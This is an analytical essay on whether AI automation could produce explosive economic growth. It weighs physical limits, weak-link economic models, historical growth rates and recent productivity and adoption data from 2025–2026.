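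Replacing fossil fuels slows growth because other energy sources need more capital. With wartime-style operation, and before accounting for delays and consumption, the doubling time rises from 0.9 years with fossil fuels to 1.5 with solar panels and batteries, or 1.4 with nuclear power, at projected 2030 costs. The figures in the earlier table include a much smaller slowdown, so they are probably too optimistic for an economy that stops burning fossil fuels.

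The ultimate limit on growth, the energy Earth receives from the sun, is far above current energy use. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and Trammell and Korinek put the ratio above 5,000. If energy use rose in step with output, a thousandfold increase would take 26 years at 30% annual growth, or ten years if output doubled annually. In practice, growth would slow sooner because solar panels could not cover the whole planet.

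### Land and minerals

Cities and other built-up areas occupy about 1.5 million of Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If they expanded in proportion to output, and output grew 30% a year, they would cover all of it in 16 years. People would also need some of that land for food and want to keep some of it wild. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that land and energy leave room for output to grow roughly a hundredfold, which is enough for explosive growth for a time but not permanently.

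Scarce resources could hold back growth long before they ran out. Trammell and Korinek model an economy in which land is fixed but machines can partly make up for it. Natural resources now earn less than 5% of income. If that share is 5%, the long-run growth rate is 20 times the rate at which technology improves, so technology improving by 1% a year leads to growth of 20% a year. But growth approaches that rate slowly. If capital is initially worth three years of output, investment is 25% of output and depreciation is 5% a year, growth is 4.2% at first and still only 5.5% after twenty years. If machines were poor substitutes for land, output would eventually stop growing.

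Metals are a smaller problem than energy. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, so miners have to process more rock for each tonne of metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that mining a tonne of copper would require 1.4 times as much capital as it does now if the economy doubled in size, and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, and iron would hardly become more expensive to mine. Over the economy's first several doublings, the rising cost of mining metals would reduce the maximum growth rate by only about 2 percentage points.

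Some rarer metals are harder to replace. In an economy ten times as large, mining a tonne of dysprosium, used in heat-resistant magnets, or iridium, used in some hydrogen equipment, would take about seven times as much capital. Magnets without rare earths exist but are much weaker, so manufacturers would have to redesign some products. The calculation does not include the time that would take.

### Chip plants

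Automated workers, including robots, need computing power. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI were as capable and efficient as the brain. This capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, matching the 165 million people in the US labour force would take a little over three years. If each worker needed ten times as much computing power, that would add almost three years. Estimates of the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude, so the delay could be much longer or disappear.

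Keeping up this pace would require many more chip plants, and the input–output calculation may underestimate their cost. It gives each detailed industry the average capital needs of a broader group. It therefore assigns chip plants the same capital needs per dollar of output as electronics manufacturing in general, although advanced chip plants are among the most expensive factories in the world.

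### Construction time and permits

Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. Builders use materials gradually, so the average delay between using them and starting production is only about half the construction time. If the delay is three months for equipment and a long two years for buildings, an economy that reinvests everything would double in 1.5 years, compared with 0.9 years without delays.

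The calculation leaves out permits. Waiting for a permit ties up little capital, so companies could partly avoid the delay by applying early. But if output doubles every year, a company facing a two-year wait would have to seek approval for four times its present capacity. Local opposition, which data centres already face, could make such plans impossible in some places.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider it unlikely that regulation will prevent explosive growth, because countries that allowed automation would gain so much. They give the example of England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial technology to itself. People smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually repealed the bans. This is a good reason to doubt that a worldwide halt would be permanent, but it is a less convincing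 reason to rule out delays of five or ten years, which matter for a twenty-year forecast.

### The fastest growth on record

China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. They argue that explosive growth requires only doubling the higher rate, and that AI could help build the new capital. East Asian countries have saved 40% of their output. If an economy invests that much and loses 5% of its capital each year, it grows by 10% a year when its capital is worth 2.7 years of output. To grow by 30% a year, it must produce the same output with less capital, worth only 1.1 years of output.

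China's growth may overstate what is possible for the world as a whole, because China was catching up with richer countries. It could adopt methods and buy machines that others had already developed, and move farm workers into more productive jobs. The world has no richer economy to copy or import from. China's growth may also understate what is possible, because an automated economy could manufacture workers and China could not. Its record shows that factories, power stations and cities can expand at around 10% a year for a long time. A single year at 15% in one country is much weaker evidence that the whole world could keep growing at 30%.

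Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate the chance of an unexpected physical limit. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and in that time one major bottleneck appeared, when population stopped rising with output. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. They think the true chance is substantially lower, because the limits they can identify leave so much room for faster growth. The 40% is based on only one past bottleneck, so it supports little more than the conclusion that there may be limits nobody has thought of.

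They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at "about even", and warn that the models go far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) similarly calls their review and Davidson's report useful thought experiments with limited methods. Binder's physical data partly address this criticism, because they come from real industries. But nobody has data on an economy without workers, and his growth rates depend on machines being able to do every job in mines, factories and building sites.

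## How much would the work that still needs people hold growth back?

If machines do most of the work in an economy almost for free but people still have to do the rest, the gain depends on how well more machine work can make up for the scarce human work. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber O-ring seals brittle, and better engines or computers would not have saved it. Conversable Economist describes how this accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of weak links, in which the hardest part to improve limits the whole.

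The elasticity of substitution measures how strong such a limit is. Suppose the price of one task halves relative to the others. If the elasticity is 1, firms use twice as much of the task and spend as much on it as before. If it is 0.5, they use only 41% more, so their spending on it falls by 29%. If it is zero, they use no more of it, just as a carmaker needs four wheels per car however cheap wheels become.

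An elasticity of 0.5 makes the arithmetic simple. With two tasks, total output *Y* is given by

1/*Y* = *a*/*Y*₁ + *b*/*Y*₂

where *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the amounts of each task, and *a* and *b* are constants. The first task's share of income, *s*, is its share of the sum on the right. If machines provide unlimited amounts of this task, its term drops to zero and the sum shrinks to 1 − *s* of its former size. Output is then 1/(1 − *s*) times as large as before. For any elasticity σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that output is multiplied by

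(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| What becomes free | Share of income | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half the economy | 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Nine tenths of the economy | 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They assume that half of all labour income pays for work someone could do remotely on a computer. Unlimited amounts of that work would then make the economy only 19% larger. If the elasticity were 1 or more, unlimited amounts of even one task would make output infinite.

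The formula keeps all other inputs fixed, so the people who used to do the cognitive work contribute nothing afterwards. If they all moved to manual tasks and did them as well as the people already doing them, labour in those tasks would double, and the gain would be 48% rather than 19%. The formula also leaves out new inventions and investment. The 2% figure for software measures the software publishing industry, so it probably leaves out much of the software that other firms write for themselves.

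Jones says that making 17 of the 20 links in a chain of tasks infinitely strong can have modest effects. If all the links are equally important, output rises to 2.3 times its original level when the elasticity of substitution between links is 0.3, and to 6.7 times when it is 0.5.

### Why cheap things become a small part of the economy

When the elasticity is below 1, a task that becomes cheaper also becomes a smaller share of total spending. Suppose the task starts at a third of total spending and the elasticity is 0.5. If machines provide ten times as much of it, output rises by 43% and the task's share falls to about 5%. Another tenfold increase adds only 4.5% to output.

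Computers are the standard example. They have become far more powerful, but Jones and Tonetti find that their share of US business income has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* notes that households spend many times more on housing, transport or health care than on computers and software. Aghion and colleagues connect this pattern to Baumol's cost disease, in which growth depends on work that is essential but hard to improve.

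The falling share is good evidence that computing has been a poor substitute for other inputs. But in the late 1990s the share rose from 3.7% to 4.3%, even though computers were getting cheaper then too. AI could go through a similar phase while firms find new uses for it. The figures come from statistics published in 2024, so they leave out most of the recent spending on AI chips.

### What automation has contributed so far

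Jones and Tonetti use US data from 1950 to 2023 to estimate how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, production consists of a fixed list of tasks, and firms give each task to machines or people, whichever is cheaper. When a firm switches from people to machines, both cost the same, so switching brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later, because the machines keep improving while people get only slightly better at their tasks.

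By one estimate, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Since capital earned 35% of income on average, this contributed about 0.35 × 3.6 = 1.3 points a year to total factor productivity growth. That is slightly more than the total growth of 1.2% a year.

If machines had only ever done the tasks they did in 1950, at least 87% of this growth would not have happened, even with machines improving just as fast. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of reaching 42%, so the improvements would have affected a smaller and smaller part of the economy.

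These results depend on an unusual measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half this, the estimated gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. Lowering the elasticity to 0.1 has less effect, leaving a gap of 2.2 points and a loss of 57% of growth.

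The estimates have also changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft put the gap at 5 points or more. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, attributes only about half of past growth to automation. The figures above come from the March draft, which is still marked as preliminary.

### Two paths for the coming decades

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback loop between output, research and machines. In their model, new ideas improve machines a lot and people a little, so machines take over more and more tasks, including research tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that research effort must rise by 3% for each 1% of progress, close to the 3.1% that Davidson and colleagues use for the whole economy.

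One simulation assumes that automation of the business sector continues as it has in the past. The other, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the rapid improvement of computer chips, assumes that machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. The table combines inputs from the March draft with the newer results Jones presented in May.

| | Continuing the past | Moore's Law Everywhere |
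|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Economic growth in 2040 | 2.3% | 13.0% |
| GDP per person in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 1.04 times | 3.2 times |
| GDP per person later, compared with steady 2% growth | 1.15 times in 2060 | 23.5 times in 2050 |

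On the first path, AI makes almost no visible difference to income by 2040. The second path makes people several times richer, but its dates are too early, because the simulation begins in 2020 and the US economy has not grown by 4.7% a year since then. If the same path started in 2026, growth would reach 13% in 2046. People would then be about 4.8 times as rich as they are now, which is close to what many of the optimists expect.

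Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with one number, and growth explodes if it is above 1. In the March draft, it was 2.06 on the fast path, but income still took about 40 years to become infinite because people did some of the work in the meantime. On the slow path it was 0.95, so growth would settle at about 19% a year, but only after a very long transition.

The model also covers the case where machines can never do 3% of tasks. Growth then eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks, but on the slow path this makes no visible difference for about 75 years. For a twenty-year forecast, how fast machines take over the other tasks matters much more than whether there are a few they can never do.

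### The race between automation and weak links

Jones and Tonetti's equations make it possible to calculate how fast AI would have to take over new tasks to overcome weak links, as Davidson and colleagues argue it can. If the labour share stays constant, and leaving aside sources of growth unrelated to particular tasks,

growth in GDP per person = people's own improvement + *x*/(1 − σ)

where *x* is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If *x* is constant, growth is constant too, however high *x* is. For growth to explode, *x* has to keep rising, so each halving of people's share of tasks must take less time than the one before.

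Each time the number of tasks that still need people halves, GDP per person rises 2.7-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Twice as many people can work on each remaining task, which doubles output, and having fewer tasks that hold back production multiplies it by another 1.35. If the elasticity is 0.5, GDP per person rises fourfold.

The next table shows how quickly people's share of tasks would have to halve to sustain various growth rates, if people themselves improve by 0.5% a year.

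| Yearly growth in GDP per person | Halving time if σ = 0.3 | Halving time if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 years | 32 years |
| 10% | 11 years | 15 years |
| 15% | 7 years | 10 years |
| 30% | 4 years | 5 years |

At the historical pace of 1.7% a year, the share of tasks done by people takes 41 years to halve. By Jones and Tonetti's count, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If AI and robots cut this to just under 5% within twenty years, people would be about seven times as rich, even with the low elasticity of 0.3. The optimists' forecast could therefore hold despite weak links, but only if automation were about four times as fast as in the past.

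The calculation also assumes there are enough machines. If chips or electricity became scarce, capital's share of income would rise and growth would be lower than in the table.

Automation could also slow as it nears completion. In the model from *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), machines learn new tasks from data, and people's share of tasks shrinks as a power of time. For example, it might fall to 10% after ten years, 5% after twenty and 2.5% after forty, with each halving taking twice as long as the one before. Growth still explodes in the model once people can invest in more capital, so a slow decline in people's share of tasks is not enough to rule out an explosion.

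### Is the past a good guide to the pace?

Coey's main complaint in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) is that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI. Coey was responding to an early draft, but later drafts have the same structure. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, whereas real companies have strong incentives to aim their research at bottlenecks. Companies have always had these incentives, though, so the historical pace of automation already includes their effect.

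Coey also doubts that research will keep working as it did, because AI may help scientists find and combine earlier results, which would make new ideas easier to find. The model is very sensitive to how hard ideas are to find. If each 1% of progress required 2% more research effort rather than 3%, the feedback number on the slow path would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode, though that could still take many decades.

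Another suggestion is to add digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI, to Jones and Tonetti's model. An AI system that can do a task already counts as capital in the model, so digital workers would change the results mainly by taking over human tasks faster than earlier machines did. The model also has no feedback loop within AI research. This loop could greatly increase *x*, but only if the resulting AI is good at the tasks people still do, not just at finding better algorithms.

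Finally, Coey points out that people often work with AI on a task. A nurse with a good diagnostic system may treat more patients even if the system can't replace the nurse. If such tools made people better at the remaining tasks by 3% a year instead of 0.5%, growth would be 2.5 percentage points higher without further automation. But in Jones and Tonetti's accounts, people's improvement at their own tasks and all other unexplained sources of growth together contributed about −0.1% a year, despite decades of better tools.

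The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts most of the framework but thinks even the fast path is too slow, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, so the data could hardly reflect the effect of AI systems that learn many kinds of task. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, because the remaining problems are mostly ordinary hardware engineering and a shortage of training data and computing power. Weak links such as energy would still limit growth, but few of them would involve human labour.

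This objection is partly convincing, because a century of machines that each did one job is a poor guide to a machine that can learn most jobs. But the evidence for rapid progress comes mostly from cognitive tasks with clear answers, and companies are still testing humanoid robots on trial production lines. Building enough robots would also take time. If factories made 15 million humanoids a year from 2030, the top of Epoch AI's range, they would need eleven years to make as many as the United States has workers. Robots could work longer hours than people, and production would probably keep growing, so the shortage would delay growth rather than limit it permanently.

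Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. This is wrong if energy or land becomes the weak link instead, because the elasticity then determines how much that shortage limits output.

### The elasticity is uncertain

The choice of 0.3 rests mainly on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.3 from a review of many such studies, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms can give more tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look like better substitutes than the tasks are.

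This is a good argument for an elasticity below 1, but it doesn't establish the exact value. Bayesian Investor reports that a later draft uses 0.2. Conversable Economist describes a calculation by Jones in which replacing half of all inputs raises GDP by 19%, which matches the formula's result for an elasticity of 0.2. Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula gives a feedback number on the slow path of about 0.9 for an elasticity of 0.2, 1.0 for 0.3 and 1.3 for 0.5. The available estimates therefore fall on both sides of the line between fast but steady long-run growth and explosive growth.

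The estimates also describe how firms responded to past changes in wages and prices. With more time, a firm can redesign a product or process so that it no longer needs the scarce task. For example, a restaurant that cannot find waiters can let customers order on their phones. Such substitution would make weak links hold growth back less over twenty years than over two.

### Which work could stay with people?

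Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some physical and personal work for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, calming a confused patient with dementia at night or running a kindergarten class. Jones cites the precedent of self-driving cars, which competed in a 2005 contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, and are still spreading more than twenty years later. Bayesian Investor expects machines to surpass people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

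A job can also survive when machines take over much of it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are more radiologists today because they do much more than read scans.

Experiments can limit growth even if no person runs them. A medical trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years, even if AI designs it. AI could choose better experiments, run more at once or replace some with simulations, so the limit is weaker in fields such as software and chip design than in medicine. Jones adds that people still have to decide which hypotheses to test, though AI may learn to do this too.

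Legal responsibility is different because people create this weak link deliberately. A government may require a doctor to approve each prescription or an engineer to sign off on each bridge, so that someone is answerable for mistakes. If AI prepared a thousand such decisions a day, the person approving them would have to read faster, check less or hold up the work. Governments could drop these rules once they trusted AI to make the decisions.

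People may also want other people to provide some services even when machines could provide them equally well. Jones gives art, music and sport as examples. The economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which it does not. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work as computing power expands, while some supplementary work may stay with people. A preference for human musicians would then not stop the rest of the economy from growing.

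Work that still needs people would affect measured growth because GDP weights each product by what people spend on it. Suppose that human services account for 10% of spending and never expand, while everything else grows by 30% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, GDP first grows by 27% a year. After about eight years, output is five times as large, but human services have become so expensive that they make up half of all spending, and growth has fallen to 15%. After twenty years, output is 9.5 times its starting level, close to the maximum of ten times.

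If the elasticity is 0.3, they are 2.7 times as rich after twenty years, and growth has almost stopped by then. The AI Futures Project's Plan A avoids this limit by assuming that such services contribute almost nothing to output. The studies behind the 0.3 don't help much in judging that assumption, because they measure how firms combine machines and workers, not how readily parents would give up a human teacher for a larger house.

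## How quickly do AI's abilities turn into output?

An AI system that can do a job adds nothing to output until someone uses it for that job. Growth models often assume immediate adoption or take its pace as given. Official statistics and surveys of firms give some idea of how long adoption takes in practice.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). An annual rate is how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so one good quarter can look dramatic. Growth was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026) and 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). Growth over the four quarters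 averaged an unremarkable 2.2% or so.

GDP also rises when people work more hours, so labour productivity is a better guide to AI's effect. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), dated 8 December, output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter. The earlier estimate, in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly lower. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Growth has therefore returned to its long-run average after a weak period, but about three of the seven years since 2019 came before ChatGPT's release.

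The improvement may also have causes other than AI. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. This raises the average even if nobody becomes more productive. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* found solid gains in labour productivity but only modest growth in total factor productivity, which also accounts for the equipment people work with.

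The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, part of the US central bank, estimated that generative AI raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024, Fortune (2026) reports. Total productivity rose by 3.9% over the same period, so AI would account for more than a quarter of the increase. That is a large share for a new technology, but the gain is only about half a percentage point a year.

If AI were already transforming production, productivity growth should be speeding up in the industries that use it most, relative to the others. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) compares industries by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity has grown faster in information, finance and professional services than in less exposed industries, but the trend in each group has changed little over time.

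### Building AI and using AI

Spending on AI can raise GDP before the AI produces anything. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 million, of which $6 million pays for imported servers. Investment rises by $10 million, but GDP rises by only $4 million because other countries produced the servers.

Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related investment added 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, about a third of the total, even after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic work.

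Estimates for 2025 differ even more. Gizmodo reports that economists at the St. Louis Fed attributed 39% of growth in the third quarter to AI-related investment, while the chief economist of Goldman Sachs put the contribution for the whole year at "basically zero". The estimates cover different periods, and they may also differ in how they treat imports and what they count as AI. National accounts have no separate entry for AI, and their figures for computers include ordinary office machines.

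Even a perfect accounting of AI spending would not show how much smaller the economy would be without that spending, because it also affects other investment and consumption. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that data centres are taking construction workers and equipment away from other projects. Investment in other buildings has fallen since the start of 2025. Baker also thinks AI has raised consumption, because people whose shares have gone up spend more.

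The AI industry is still small compared with the economy. According to the newsletter Import AI, US spending on computing power for AI rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 0.7% of US GDP. The highest estimate of AI revenue in spring 2026 was an annual rate of $60 billion, less than 0.2% of GDP. Revenue has grown quickly since then, and customers may gain much more from AI than they pay for it. But with sales this small, AI is unlikely to have changed the economy's total output much yet.

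### How many firms use AI, and how much?

Surveys produce very different estimates of AI use. The first three figures in the table come from a Federal Reserve comparison described by TechInformed, and the last comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026).

| Who uses AI | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, counted equally | 18% | End of 2025 |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |
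| US workers whose employer has adopted AI | 78% | Late 2025 |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% | November 2025 to January 2026 |

Part of the gap comes from differences in firm size. If one company with 1,000 employees uses AI and nine companies with ten employees each do not, only 10% of firms use AI, but 92% of workers are at a firm that does. Surveys also differ in how much AI use qualifies a firm as an adopter.

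Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives how AI was affecting their own firms. Central banks helped recruit most of the executives, and none were paid. Around nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or its productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years. On average, the executives thought AI had raised productivity by 0.29%. They expected it to add a further 1.4% over the next three years, raising output by 0.8% and reducing employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of about 2.3%.

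These executives are worth taking seriously because they know their own firms, and their past forecasts of sales and employment have been accurate. But the survey could not measure very large expected gains, because executives chose between ranges and Yotzov and colleagues counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%. Even if every executive had expected output per worker to double, the average would have been 7.5%. About 12% of executives expected a gain above 5%. If those executives actually expected 20%, the average would be 2.9% rather than 1.4%.

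The answers are also from around the start of 2026, so they predate a year of rapid progress in AI. Expectations were already rising. British executives predicted a three-year productivity gain of 1.5% in early 2025 and 1.9% by the following winter. The survey also excludes firms that do not exist yet, which could matter if new companies find it easier than old ones to build their operations around AI.

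### Why experiments find larger gains

Workplace experiments often find gains far above 1.4%. People with AI often complete some tasks 20 to 50% faster, especially in coding, customer support, research and writing, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics report cited by the bank BMO. Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found large gains among customer-support agents at a software company. But in METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers were slower with AI.

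Hours of use explain most of the difference between the experiments and the national figures. American employees in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for about 1.8 hours a week on average. If they got 20 to 50% more done in those hours, AI saved them 0.4 to 0.9 hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that is a gain of 0.9 to 2.3%, which is consistent with the St. Louis Fed's estimate of 1.1%.

Executives reported a smaller gain of 0.29%, possibly because saving time does not immediately increase sales. A marketing team that writes its advertisements in half the time may make more versions, improve their quality or go home earlier. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 734 executives, also suspect that work improves before revenue rises. Executives could also easily overlook a gain of 1%.

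Wider use of AI may still bring smaller gains than those in the experiments. The experiments concentrate on tasks that suit AI, and speeding up one task does not speed up a whole firm if the delay lies elsewhere. If programmers write code in half the time but a security review still takes three weeks, customers will get the software only a little sooner.

### Why firms take time

Soto and colleagues distinguish between the cost of running an AI system and the cost of fitting it into a firm. The computing needed for a given amount of AI work has become much cheaper, although memory chips have recently become scarce. The second cost is harder to reduce because every firm has different software, records and rules. A system that can read an insurance claim in seconds has limited use if the customer's history is spread over several old databases it cannot open.

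Reliability matters more when AI does a whole process rather than one task. Suppose a process has 50 steps and an AI system gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the process without a mistake only 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time. A firm using the less reliable system has to pay people to find the mistakes, and may save nothing. A small improvement in AI can therefore suddenly make it worth using.

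AI has to meet an even higher standard where someone is liable for its mistakes, and regulators can require proof of safety before allowing a use. Cunningham and colleagues warn that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow the use of AI even if its abilities improve faster.

Local opposition to data centres limits the supply of computing power rather than firms' willingness to use AI. Companies can build elsewhere, but this takes time and may put the data centre further from a good supply of electricity. Local opposition would slow growth most if AI became useful enough for demand to exceed the available computing power.

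Preparing for AI can even reduce measured productivity at first. Suppose a firm with 100 employees hires five more to redesign how it handles orders. If its sales stay the same for a year, sales per employee fall by almost 5%. The redesign is a valuable investment, but statistics often don't count it as one. Economists call this a productivity J-curve, because productivity dips before it rises. Soto and colleagues add that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If AI makes legal advice much cheaper and statisticians don't fully adjust for the lower price, the figures understate the gain.

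Electricity took about fifty years to change the economy, partly for similar reasons. According to Conversable Economist, Thomas Edison was only starting to experiment with electric lighting in the 1870s. He opened a power station in New York in 1882. Many factories first replaced their central steam engine with electric power but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when they gave machines their own motors and arranged them in the order of the work.

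AI may spread faster than electricity did because much of the necessary equipment already exists. An office worker needs only a computer and a subscription, whereas a factory owner had to wait for power lines and buy motors. Baslandze and colleagues found that the typical firm has made little additional capital investment for AI, unlike in earlier waves of technology. But firms still have to redesign work to use AI, which was also a slow part of electrification. Robots are more like electricity, since firms have to buy them and rebuild their workplaces around them.

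### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years requires five assumptions to all be true. They accept that such growth is possible in theory, and even that an explosion in AI capabilities is under way, but they question how quickly the economy can turn those capabilities into GDP.

The most obvious requirement is that automation across the whole economy become much faster than it is now. Jones and Tonetti's equations imply that growth of 10% a year requires the share of tasks people do to halve every 11 to 15 years, compared with 41 years at the historical pace. Epoch AI's model is less demanding, and growth in it may exceed 20% when AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating 50 to 70% of tasks. But 1.8 hours of AI use in a 40-hour week is less than 5% of working time, and during many of those hours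 AI assists a person rather than replacing one.

Double-digit GDP growth also requires people to keep spending a large share of their money on automated goods. Suppose the output of automated goods grows by 30% a year and that of everything else by 2%. GDP then grows by at least 10% only while automated goods make up at least 29% of spending. If they start at 40% and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, GDP growth begins at about 13% but falls below 10% after roughly two years, because automated goods become so cheap that their share of spending shrinks. To sustain double-digit growth, machines would have to keep taking over new kinds of work. This is the weak-link problem again, and it is the best reason to doubt that a narrow boom would be enough to sustain such growth.

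Scarce inputs are a related difficulty. Baker reports that prices of computers and related equipment, which had been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026 because demand for chips was so high. New chip plants should eventually relieve the shortage, but the price rise shows that even the AI industry cannot expand as fast as its customers would like.

Moll and Imas's next condition is that someone buys the output and firms invest to produce it. An economy's total income equals the value of its output, so people could in principle afford everything that machines make. But if most of the income went to people who already had nearly everything they wanted, they would have to invest it rather than spend it, and firms build factories only when they expect customers. Investment has not been the problem so far, as US spending on AI computing power has grown about 2.4-fold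 each year. Consumption looks more fragile. Baker attributes its growth largely to rising share prices, which could fall.

The assumption that AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value is stricter than necessary. If an economy would otherwise grow by 12% a year, incidents would have to destroy almost 2% of its productive capacity every year to bring growth down to 10%. A single attack that stopped a tenth of production for a month would reduce that year's output by less than 1%. The indirect effect could be larger, because firms might respond to a serious attack by no longer giving AI systems access to their payments, machinery or customer records, which would slow automation everywhere.

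Finally, AI has to make technology improve explosively by automating research. The evidence for this is mixed. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, but a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback loop is too weak for acceleration to sustain itself. Double-digit growth does not strictly require explosive technological progress, however, because a fully automated economy could reach it just by building more machines. Full automation is far beyond what exists today, so faster research may still be the quickest way to achieve it.

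If each of the five assumptions had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all of them held would be only 33%. But they are not independent, because AI that could do all kinds of research would probably also automate other work faster. This makes the combination more likely than the calculation implies. Such AI might also be better at attacking computer systems. Moll and Imas's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that growth will reach double digits by the late 2030s, but it does not give a probability.

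People at AI companies plausibly expect too much because they extrapolate from their own work to the rest of the economy, and programming is among the easiest kinds of work to automate. The opposite mistake is also possible. A hotel manager who has seen little change may be just as poor a judge of what the next generation of AI will do.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The historical delays came largely from work that people had to do, such as redesigning factories and training staff to use electric motors. AI may be able to do some of this work. An AI agent that can write software can also connect a firm's old databases, move its records and test the new system. AI systems can explain to staff how to use them, and they increasingly do not need step-by-step instructions. More capable AI would then reduce the cost of adopting AI, and competition from firms that had already adopted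 it would push the others to do the same.

AI cannot remove every delay in this way. It can prepare an application to a regulator, but the regulator still has to decide. It can propose a new division of labour between departments, but managers who would lose staff or influence may resist. A hospital may want to watch a system work for a year before relying on it.

AI use is already growing quickly. In less than a year, British executives increased their average use from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. If use rose by half every year, 1.5 hours a week would become more than 11 in five years, a large share of working time. But the early growth of a new product often slows once the most eager users have adopted it.

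The small effects measured so far fit both a slow and a fast path. Suppose AI now adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. On a slow path, this contribution grows by a tenth each year and reaches 0.7 points after four years. On a fast path, it doubles each year and reaches 8 points. But after one year, the paths differ by less than half a point. US productivity growth changed by 0.7 points between 2023 and 2024, so nobody could tell from one year's data which path the economy was on.

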